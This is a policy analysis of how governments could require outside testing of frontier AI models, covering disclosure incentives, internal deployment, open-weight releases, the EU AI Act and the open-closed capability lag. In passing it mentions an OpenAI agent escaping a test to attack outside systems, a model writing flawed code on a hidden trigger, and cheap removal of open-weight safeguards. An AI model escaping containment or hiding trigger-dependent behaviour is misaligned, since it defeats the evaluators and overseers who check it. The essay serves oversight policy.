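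A public register would fix much of this. Before each outside test began, the developer or evaluator would enter the question being tested, the version used and the planned finishing date. Everyone could then see, for example, that ten tests had started but results had been reported for only five. The entry needn't reveal dangerous details. The evaluator would send the full report to the authority, and the public would get a copy without secrets. Illinois will similarly require developers to publish a summary and a redacted copy of each audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

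A register of outside tests would still miss the tests a developer runs privately. M's developer could try 50 tests in-house, find the ten that M passes and invite outsiders to run only those. Evaluators should therefore choose their own tests and see a complete list of the tests the developer has run.

### Avoiding the bad news

Requiring full disclosure can discourage testing. Suppose the law requires M's developer to disclose any bad result but accepts "we have no result" as an excuse. If the developer runs the pathogen test, it has a 40% chance of having to disclose a result that costs it $300 million. A good result gains it nothing, since M could launch without one. Testing has an expected cost of $120 million plus the price of the test, so a developer that cares only about profit won't test.

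*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) analyses a milder version of this problem, in which customers respond to what a firm reveals. In an invented example, a firm earns $80 million if it publishes a good test result and $30 million if it publishes a bad one, and the two results are equally likely.

| | If the firm must publish any result | If the firm may stay silent |
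|---|---|---|
| Profit without a test | $50 million, because customers assume an average risk | $45 million, because customers suspect that it may be hiding something |
| Average profit with a test | $55 million | $62.5 million, because the firm hides a bad result and still earns $45 million |
| Most it would pay for a test | $5 million | $17.5 million |

If the test costs $10 million, the firm runs it only if it is allowed to withhold a bad result. As in Dye's model, where some managers have no information to disclose, outsiders can't tell whether a silent firm has a bad result, so the firm can keep one hidden.

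Polinsky and Shavell show that voluntary disclosure can be better for society if the good news from the extra testing it encourages is worth more than the bad news it lets firms hide. This is a weak argument for secrecy about dangerous AI, where the purpose of the test is to find the bad news. A better argument is that a developer that tests privately may fix what it finds, which makes the public safer even if it never hears about the problem. A developer that avoids testing for fear of disclosure can't fix anything. Polinsky and Shavell's basic model leaves this argument out because it assumes that firms can learn a product's risk but not reduce it.

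Less testing isn't always worse, either. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concluded that voluntary disclosure leads people to spend too much on acquiring information, and favoured mandatory disclosure for sellers. For example, a developer might pay for another favourable benchmark that helps its sales but provides no useful information.

In theory, full liability could also remove the problem, but no AI company could pay for the harm from a pandemic. If a firm always had to pay for all the harm its product did, customers would no longer need to know the risk, and Polinsky and Shavell find that the two disclosure rules would then have the same effect.

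The more practical remedy is a duty to test. Polinsky and Shavell note that if the state could perfectly control how much firms investigate their products, it should also make them disclose what they learn. But regulators don't know enough to specify every useful test. American rules require bicycle makers to test their brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers must expose a mattress to a flame for 30 minutes, but don't have to test whether its smoke is poisonous.

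A fixed list of AI tests would leave similar gaps, and a developer would have good reason not to look beyond the list. A better duty would combine a short list of required tests with time for evaluators to investigate their own suspicions. The authority should treat a missing result on any required test as a failure. M's developer would then risk nothing extra by learning the result, and might save $300 million if it was good.

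### Keeping the model in-house

If these duties apply only to released models, a developer can avoid them all by keeping M for its own staff, who may use it to write code, run experiments and train other models. The AI Act's research exemption may allow this, but the duties in the Senate's bill would apply from the start of training.

Internal use can be dangerous too. A thief could steal M from the company's servers, or M could attack outside systems, as OpenAI's agent did when it escaped from a test. Brundage and colleagues cite at least two frontier companies that have already had AI research stolen. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders finished testing GPT-5, and later GPT-5.5, only after the company had deployed the models broadly inside the company. Meta reported that outside tests of Muse Spark ended before broad internal deployment, so it is possible to finish testing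 earlier.

Internal use also weakens the penalty for refusing. Suppose the developer uses M to train a smaller model that passes every test and earns $80 million a month. Keeping M off the market then costs the developer $20 million a month instead of $100 million, and it still has M.

California's law covers internal use to some extent. The safety plans it requires large developers to publish must cover models they use only internally, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). But a plan can be vague. Stelling and colleagues scored the plans of 12 companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The best plan got 34%, the median was 18%, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit. The scores reflect what each plan promised, so a company may do more in practice.

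Testing every experimental model for 20 days would be impractical, because a developer may train dozens of versions in a month. A workable rule could require testing before a developer gives a model above a certain size to more than a small research team, or lets it act on the company's systems without close supervision. A developer would then have to test M in April if it wanted a thousand engineers to use M in May, regardless of its plans for June.

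The authority would also need a way to find undisclosed models. Brundage and colleagues suggest compute accounting, which compares a company's computing power with the uses it reports. If a tenth of the chips have no recorded use for two months, inspectors can ask what they were running. The method is still difficult to apply, so for now auditors would have to rely mostly on what the company and its employees tell them. Any rule about internal models therefore needs legal protection for whistleblowers.

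## Does the rule work for open-weight models?

A developer can stop evaluators from testing a model it keeps in-house, but not one whose weights it has published. If the weights go online in June and the developer turns evaluators away in July, the evaluators can still download the model and test it. By refusing, the developer withholds only what isn't in the download, such as training records and unreleased versions.

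Publishing a model's weights also limits what a restriction can do. When the US government restricted Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic could take them offline because it controlled access to them. If it had published the weights, people with copies could have kept using the models.

This makes testing before release more valuable. Suppose, with invented figures, that M has a 2% chance of being dangerous, that a dangerous M would do $1 billion of harm, and that waiting for a reliable test costs $5 million. If M is closed, its developer can shut it down when trouble appears, perhaps after 5% of the harm has occurred. Testing first then saves an expected $1 million, less than the delay costs. If the weights are public, nobody can shut M down, so testing first saves an expected $20 million.

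Under a refusal rule, publishing M's weights also shouldn't be enough to end a restriction. Otherwise, a developer restricted for turning evaluators away could end the restriction by releasing M to everyone, including the evaluators.

### Tests that need no permission

The US testing centre, then called CAISI, published five reports on Chinese open-weight models between January 2025 and August 2026, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*. CAISI says it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, using 16 benchmarks to compare 35 models. Digital Watch reported the overall result under the title *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. In July CAISI reported that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, would help users write exploits (code that takes advantage of software flaws). The model also blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than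 American models did, but seemed harder to hijack than other Chinese open-weight models.

Britain and the United States jointly tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Moonshot released the model on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The joint report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), appeared on 23 July, before the weights were due. One test was ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks in which a model tries to exploit known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, but never ran code of its choice on the target. The best American models did so on about 20 tasks.

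The evaluators also had Kimi K3 attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that nobody was defending. It got to step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the attack once in ten attempts. Because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, the evaluators could run only some of their usual tests, so even a public model may be hard to test fully before its weights are released.

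Japan's AI Safety Institute published results for the newer GLM-5.3 on 30 October, again using ExploitBench. At first GLM-5.3 scored lower than its predecessor. Staff checked the logs and found that it had never submitted code for grading on 32 of the 41 tasks. They changed three settings that affected how the model used its earlier reasoning, and its score rose almost fourteenfold. The scores below come from *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

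| Who tested GLM-5.3 | Conditions | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | The company's own published result | About 8.7 |
| US testing centre | Best of three attempts at each task | About 9.8 |
| Japan's institute, at first | One attempt at each task | 0.61 |
| Japan's institute, with new settings | One attempt at each task | 8.34 |

Three organisations ended up with similar scores, a comparison that outsiders can seldom make for a closed model. But the first Japanese result shows that an evaluator working alone can badly underestimate a model by using the wrong settings, which a cooperative developer could have corrected in an email.

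Even a well-run test leaves some questions unanswered. The V8 flaws are public, so GLM-5.3 may have seen fixes or exploits for them in training, and evaluators can't tell from the score whether it worked out its attacks or remembered them. The tests also used V8 alone, without the other protections in a real browser. And testing the downloadable model doesn't show what versions the company keeps to itself can do. Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai planned to offer GLM-5.3's most sensitive cyber functions only to verified users.

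Other people can also change the model after the test. CAISI notes that users who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well these resist clever prompts. Removing the safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing, according to a joint report led by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). Someone could also train the model on new data or connect it to better tools. Japan's institute therefore warns that failing to find an ability doesn't prove that the model lacks it. A clean result covers only the version and set-up that the evaluators tried, though a bad result is still good evidence of danger.

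Evaluators may also miss behaviour that depends on an unexpected trigger. Just Security reports that the security company CrowdStrike found DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a prompt mentioned topics that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. CrowdStrike didn't need DeepSeek's help to discover this, but it did have to think of testing prompts that mentioned those topics.

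Testing is also of little use to the public if officials don't release the results. The former State Department official who wrote the Just Security article recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results then stayed inside the Commerce Department for months.

### Where a restriction could still work

Before release, a restriction can cover every copy of the model because the developer has the only copies. Most good reasons for refusing evaluation are also weaker then. A developer that will publish M's weights in June loses little by giving them to evaluators in May, since anyone who stole them would get them only a few weeks early and competitors will soon be able to study the model anyway. The developer may still object to the delay or want to protect its training methods. But if it refuses even a short test of the weights alone, and its government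 didn't make it refuse, that is better evidence of danger than the same refusal by a closed developer would be.

Two Chinese companies have recently taken precautions before release. When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it held back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that vetted security partners evaluated the model in the meantime. In October, Moonshot said it had removed hacking-related data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training (ChinaTechNews, *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model*, 2026). Maier points out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) that nobody outside the company could check Moonshot's figures until it published the weights.

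Both companies acted voluntarily, and a foreign government would have struggled to force them to. One source of leverage is the computing power they need for training. On 16 November the United States began requiring overseas data centres that serve companies in China and several other countries to identify their end users, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026). The rule does not cover model testing, but a government could offer licences for chips or cloud services to developers that accept testing. Access to smuggled or Chinese-made chips would weaken that offer. China has more direct control over its own developers, and in October it proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware.

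After a model's weights are published, a government could ask hosting sites to remove them. This would stop some casual users, but SemiAnalysis lists GLM-5.2 on both Hugging Face, an American site, and ModelScope, a Chinese one. An order to Hugging Face wouldn't affect ModelScope or people who already had the files. A site could block exact copies automatically but would find it harder to recognise a version that someone had retrained, compressed and renamed.

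Cloud providers have more control over the use of the largest models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Maier. Even at half a byte per parameter, it needs 1.4 terabytes of memory, so most users have to rent servers or pay someone else to run it. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters and would need about 160 gigabytes, which fits in an expensive workstation. A cloud restriction would therefore affect Kimi K3's users much more than GLM-5.3's.

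Just Security suggests that the Commerce Department could use its powers over foreign technology to bar American companies from hosting Chinese models. The department used these powers in 2024 to ban the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software because of Russia's legal control over the company, regardless of the software's quality. Just Security would prefer published tests first, with restrictions that depend on the results. At present, cloud companies do little checking of their own. Microsoft is the only major provider to have said publicly that it tested a particular Chinese model, and it now leaves customers to evaluate the safety of models it doesn't sell directly.

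Customers could get around a ban on hosted services by renting a bare server and installing the model privately, or by using a foreign cloud. Criminals don't need to pay for either, since 日本時事新聞 reports that attackers have run open-weight models on hijacked cloud accounts.

Governments have the clearest authority over their own purchases. On 19 October the Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek technology from federal civilian agencies' systems (Select Committee on the CCP, *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems*, 2026). The order may also influence which models software firms and cloud providers choose (The Star, *Washington's DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models*, 2026). A House bill would go further and bar agencies from buying software built on restricted Chinese models (Zhou, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*,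 2026). A draft section of the Senate's 2027 defence bill would cover models "substantially derived" from restricted ones, so renaming a model wouldn't exempt it.

These bans depend on where a model comes from, not on whether its developer accepts tests, so DeepSeek would gain nothing under them by opening its training records. An agency that wanted more openness could instead offer to buy any model whose developer allowed a full evaluation. According to NIST, the US testing centre already has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, to support AI evaluation during procurement.

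A refusal rule would fit companies that modify open-weight models better than it fits the original developers. A company that downloads such a model, retrains it and offers it through an app usually keeps the new version private, so evaluators again need consent to examine it. The company also has local customers to lose. An authority could ask for access to the modified version and suspend the app if the company refused.

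To do that, the authority would have to know which apps contain M. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee examined the use of Chinese models at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which develops the coding tool Cursor, and concluded that much of the use across the economy is hard to track. They compare the problem with Huawei's network equipment, which Congress had to spend $5 billion to replace. They expect a model to be harder to find than a radio on a tower. Requiring companies to record which model each product started from would help, although small firms might ignore the rule.

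Controls on buyers and apps mainly protect customers from insecure or manipulated software. They do much less to stop attackers, who can ignore rules about procurement and record-keeping once they have the weights. According to public reports that the committees cite, someone used an open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model to breach several large banks and other financial institutions in South Korea in late September and early October.

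### Who is responsible under the EU AI Act?

Under the AI Act, open-source developers don't have to prepare technical documentation for the AI Office or for companies that build on their models, and those outside the EU don't have to appoint a representative there. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. To qualify for these exemptions, a developer has to publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model.

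These exemptions don't apply if the model has systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10^25 training operations. M's developer would then have the same duties as the developer of a closed model, including reporting serious incidents and giving the Commission access to evaluate M. The Commission could also request a recall, but the developer could do no more than stop distributing M and ask people to delete it.

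Some models called open don't qualify for the exemptions. Kimi K3's licence requires companies that sell access to models and have annual revenue above $20 million to make a separate agreement with Moonshot. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, a licence with this kind of commercial condition isn't open-source for the purposes of the Act. GLM-5.3's MIT licence, which allows almost any use, would count as open-source.

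Under the same guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes legally responsible for it as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. The new provider's duties cover only the modification, unless the result has systemic risk. This exempts thousands of companies that make small adjustments, but also people who remove safeguards. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10^24, roughly a thousand times the computing that a few thousand dollars can rent. The original developer should therefore have to test, before publishing M, how dangerous it becomes once someone removes its safeguards.

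The guidelines also say that if a developer clearly excludes the EU from its release, and another company builds the model into a product and sells it there, that company counts as the model's provider. The AI Office could at least ask that company for access, though the company may know nothing about how the original developer trained the model.

### How much time does a restriction on closed models buy?

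If a government restricts a closed model because its developer refused testing, an open-weight model may soon offer the same abilities. Sebastian Raschka's December 2026 analysis *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* put the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best public closed models. For hacking ability, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated a gap of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated six to seven months in October.

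The measured lag of open models depends partly on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for a public benchmark, deliberately or not, so the longer estimate may be more accurate for new problems.

Suppose M is a closed model and a government bans it in June because its developer refused a test. If open-weight models lag closed ones by three to seven months, a comparable model would become available to download sometime between September and January. A three-week delay for testing would end well before then. But for the last five to nine months of a year-long ban, customers still couldn't use M, even though anyone who wanted its dangerous abilities could get them from the downloadable model.

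However, the lag for one dangerous ability can differ from the average. Moonshot deliberately held back Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills, so the model may be three months behind overall and further behind in hacking. Z.ai, by contrast, trained GLM-5.3 to be good at security work. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported in September that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview's developer had considered that model too dangerous for general release.

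A restriction might also lengthen the lag, because a closed model is harder to copy when few people can use it. Some developers train their models on the answers of stronger ones, a method called distillation. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, has said that Moonshot did this with Anthropic's Fable 5. Zhou reports Anthropic's claim that its new defences against distillation have cut by 90% to 99% the amount of reasoning that outsiders can extract. If so, a restriction would add less protection for Anthropic's models than for those of a company with weaker defences.

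Even a few months can help if defenders use them well. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the fixes. While a comparable closed model is restricted, software companies could shorten the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it to users.

An American export rule of January 2025 took the lag into account by exempting open-weight models and closed models less powerful than the best open ones, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Kharon reported that the Commerce Department dropped the rule that May and told officials not to enforce it in the meantime. Such an exemption avoids pointless restrictions, but it also lets one company free its competitors' models from control by publishing the weights of a dangerous model.

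### University labs and small companies

A refusal rule could stop a university from publishing a harmless model. The cheapest audits that Brundage and colleagues describe start at about $300,000, which could be more than a research project's entire budget. A university also earns little or nothing from releasing a model, so it has little financial reason to submit. It would probably keep the weights private, and other researchers couldn't study them. A volunteer group might publish anonymously instead.

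Supporters of a refusal rule can reply that a threshold would exempt nearly all of these projects. At $2 an hour for each chip, training a model with 10^25 operations costs roughly $14 million in computing alone, and few university labs can spend that much on one model. The threshold in the Senate's testing bill is ten times higher, at 10^26 operations.

A threshold based on computing power is harder to apply to models that build on other models. If the rule counts the computing used to train the original, a student who spends $500 adapting Kimi K3 needs a government test. But someone who spends the same amount retraining the model on dangerous virology needs no test if the rule counts only the added computing. Distillation causes a similar problem, because a small model can be trained on a large one's outputs with a fraction of the computing. An authority could keep the high threshold but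 add a narrow exception that requires testing below it when someone trains a model specifically for a listed dangerous ability.

A small developer of an open-weight model could also upload its weights privately before release, and the authority would run a short standard test at public expense. Japan's institute estimates that running all 41 ExploitBench tasks on GLM-5.3 cost $679 in model use and took about 74 hours, though its staff also had to find and fix the faulty settings. If the authority raised no concern within two weeks, the developer could publish.
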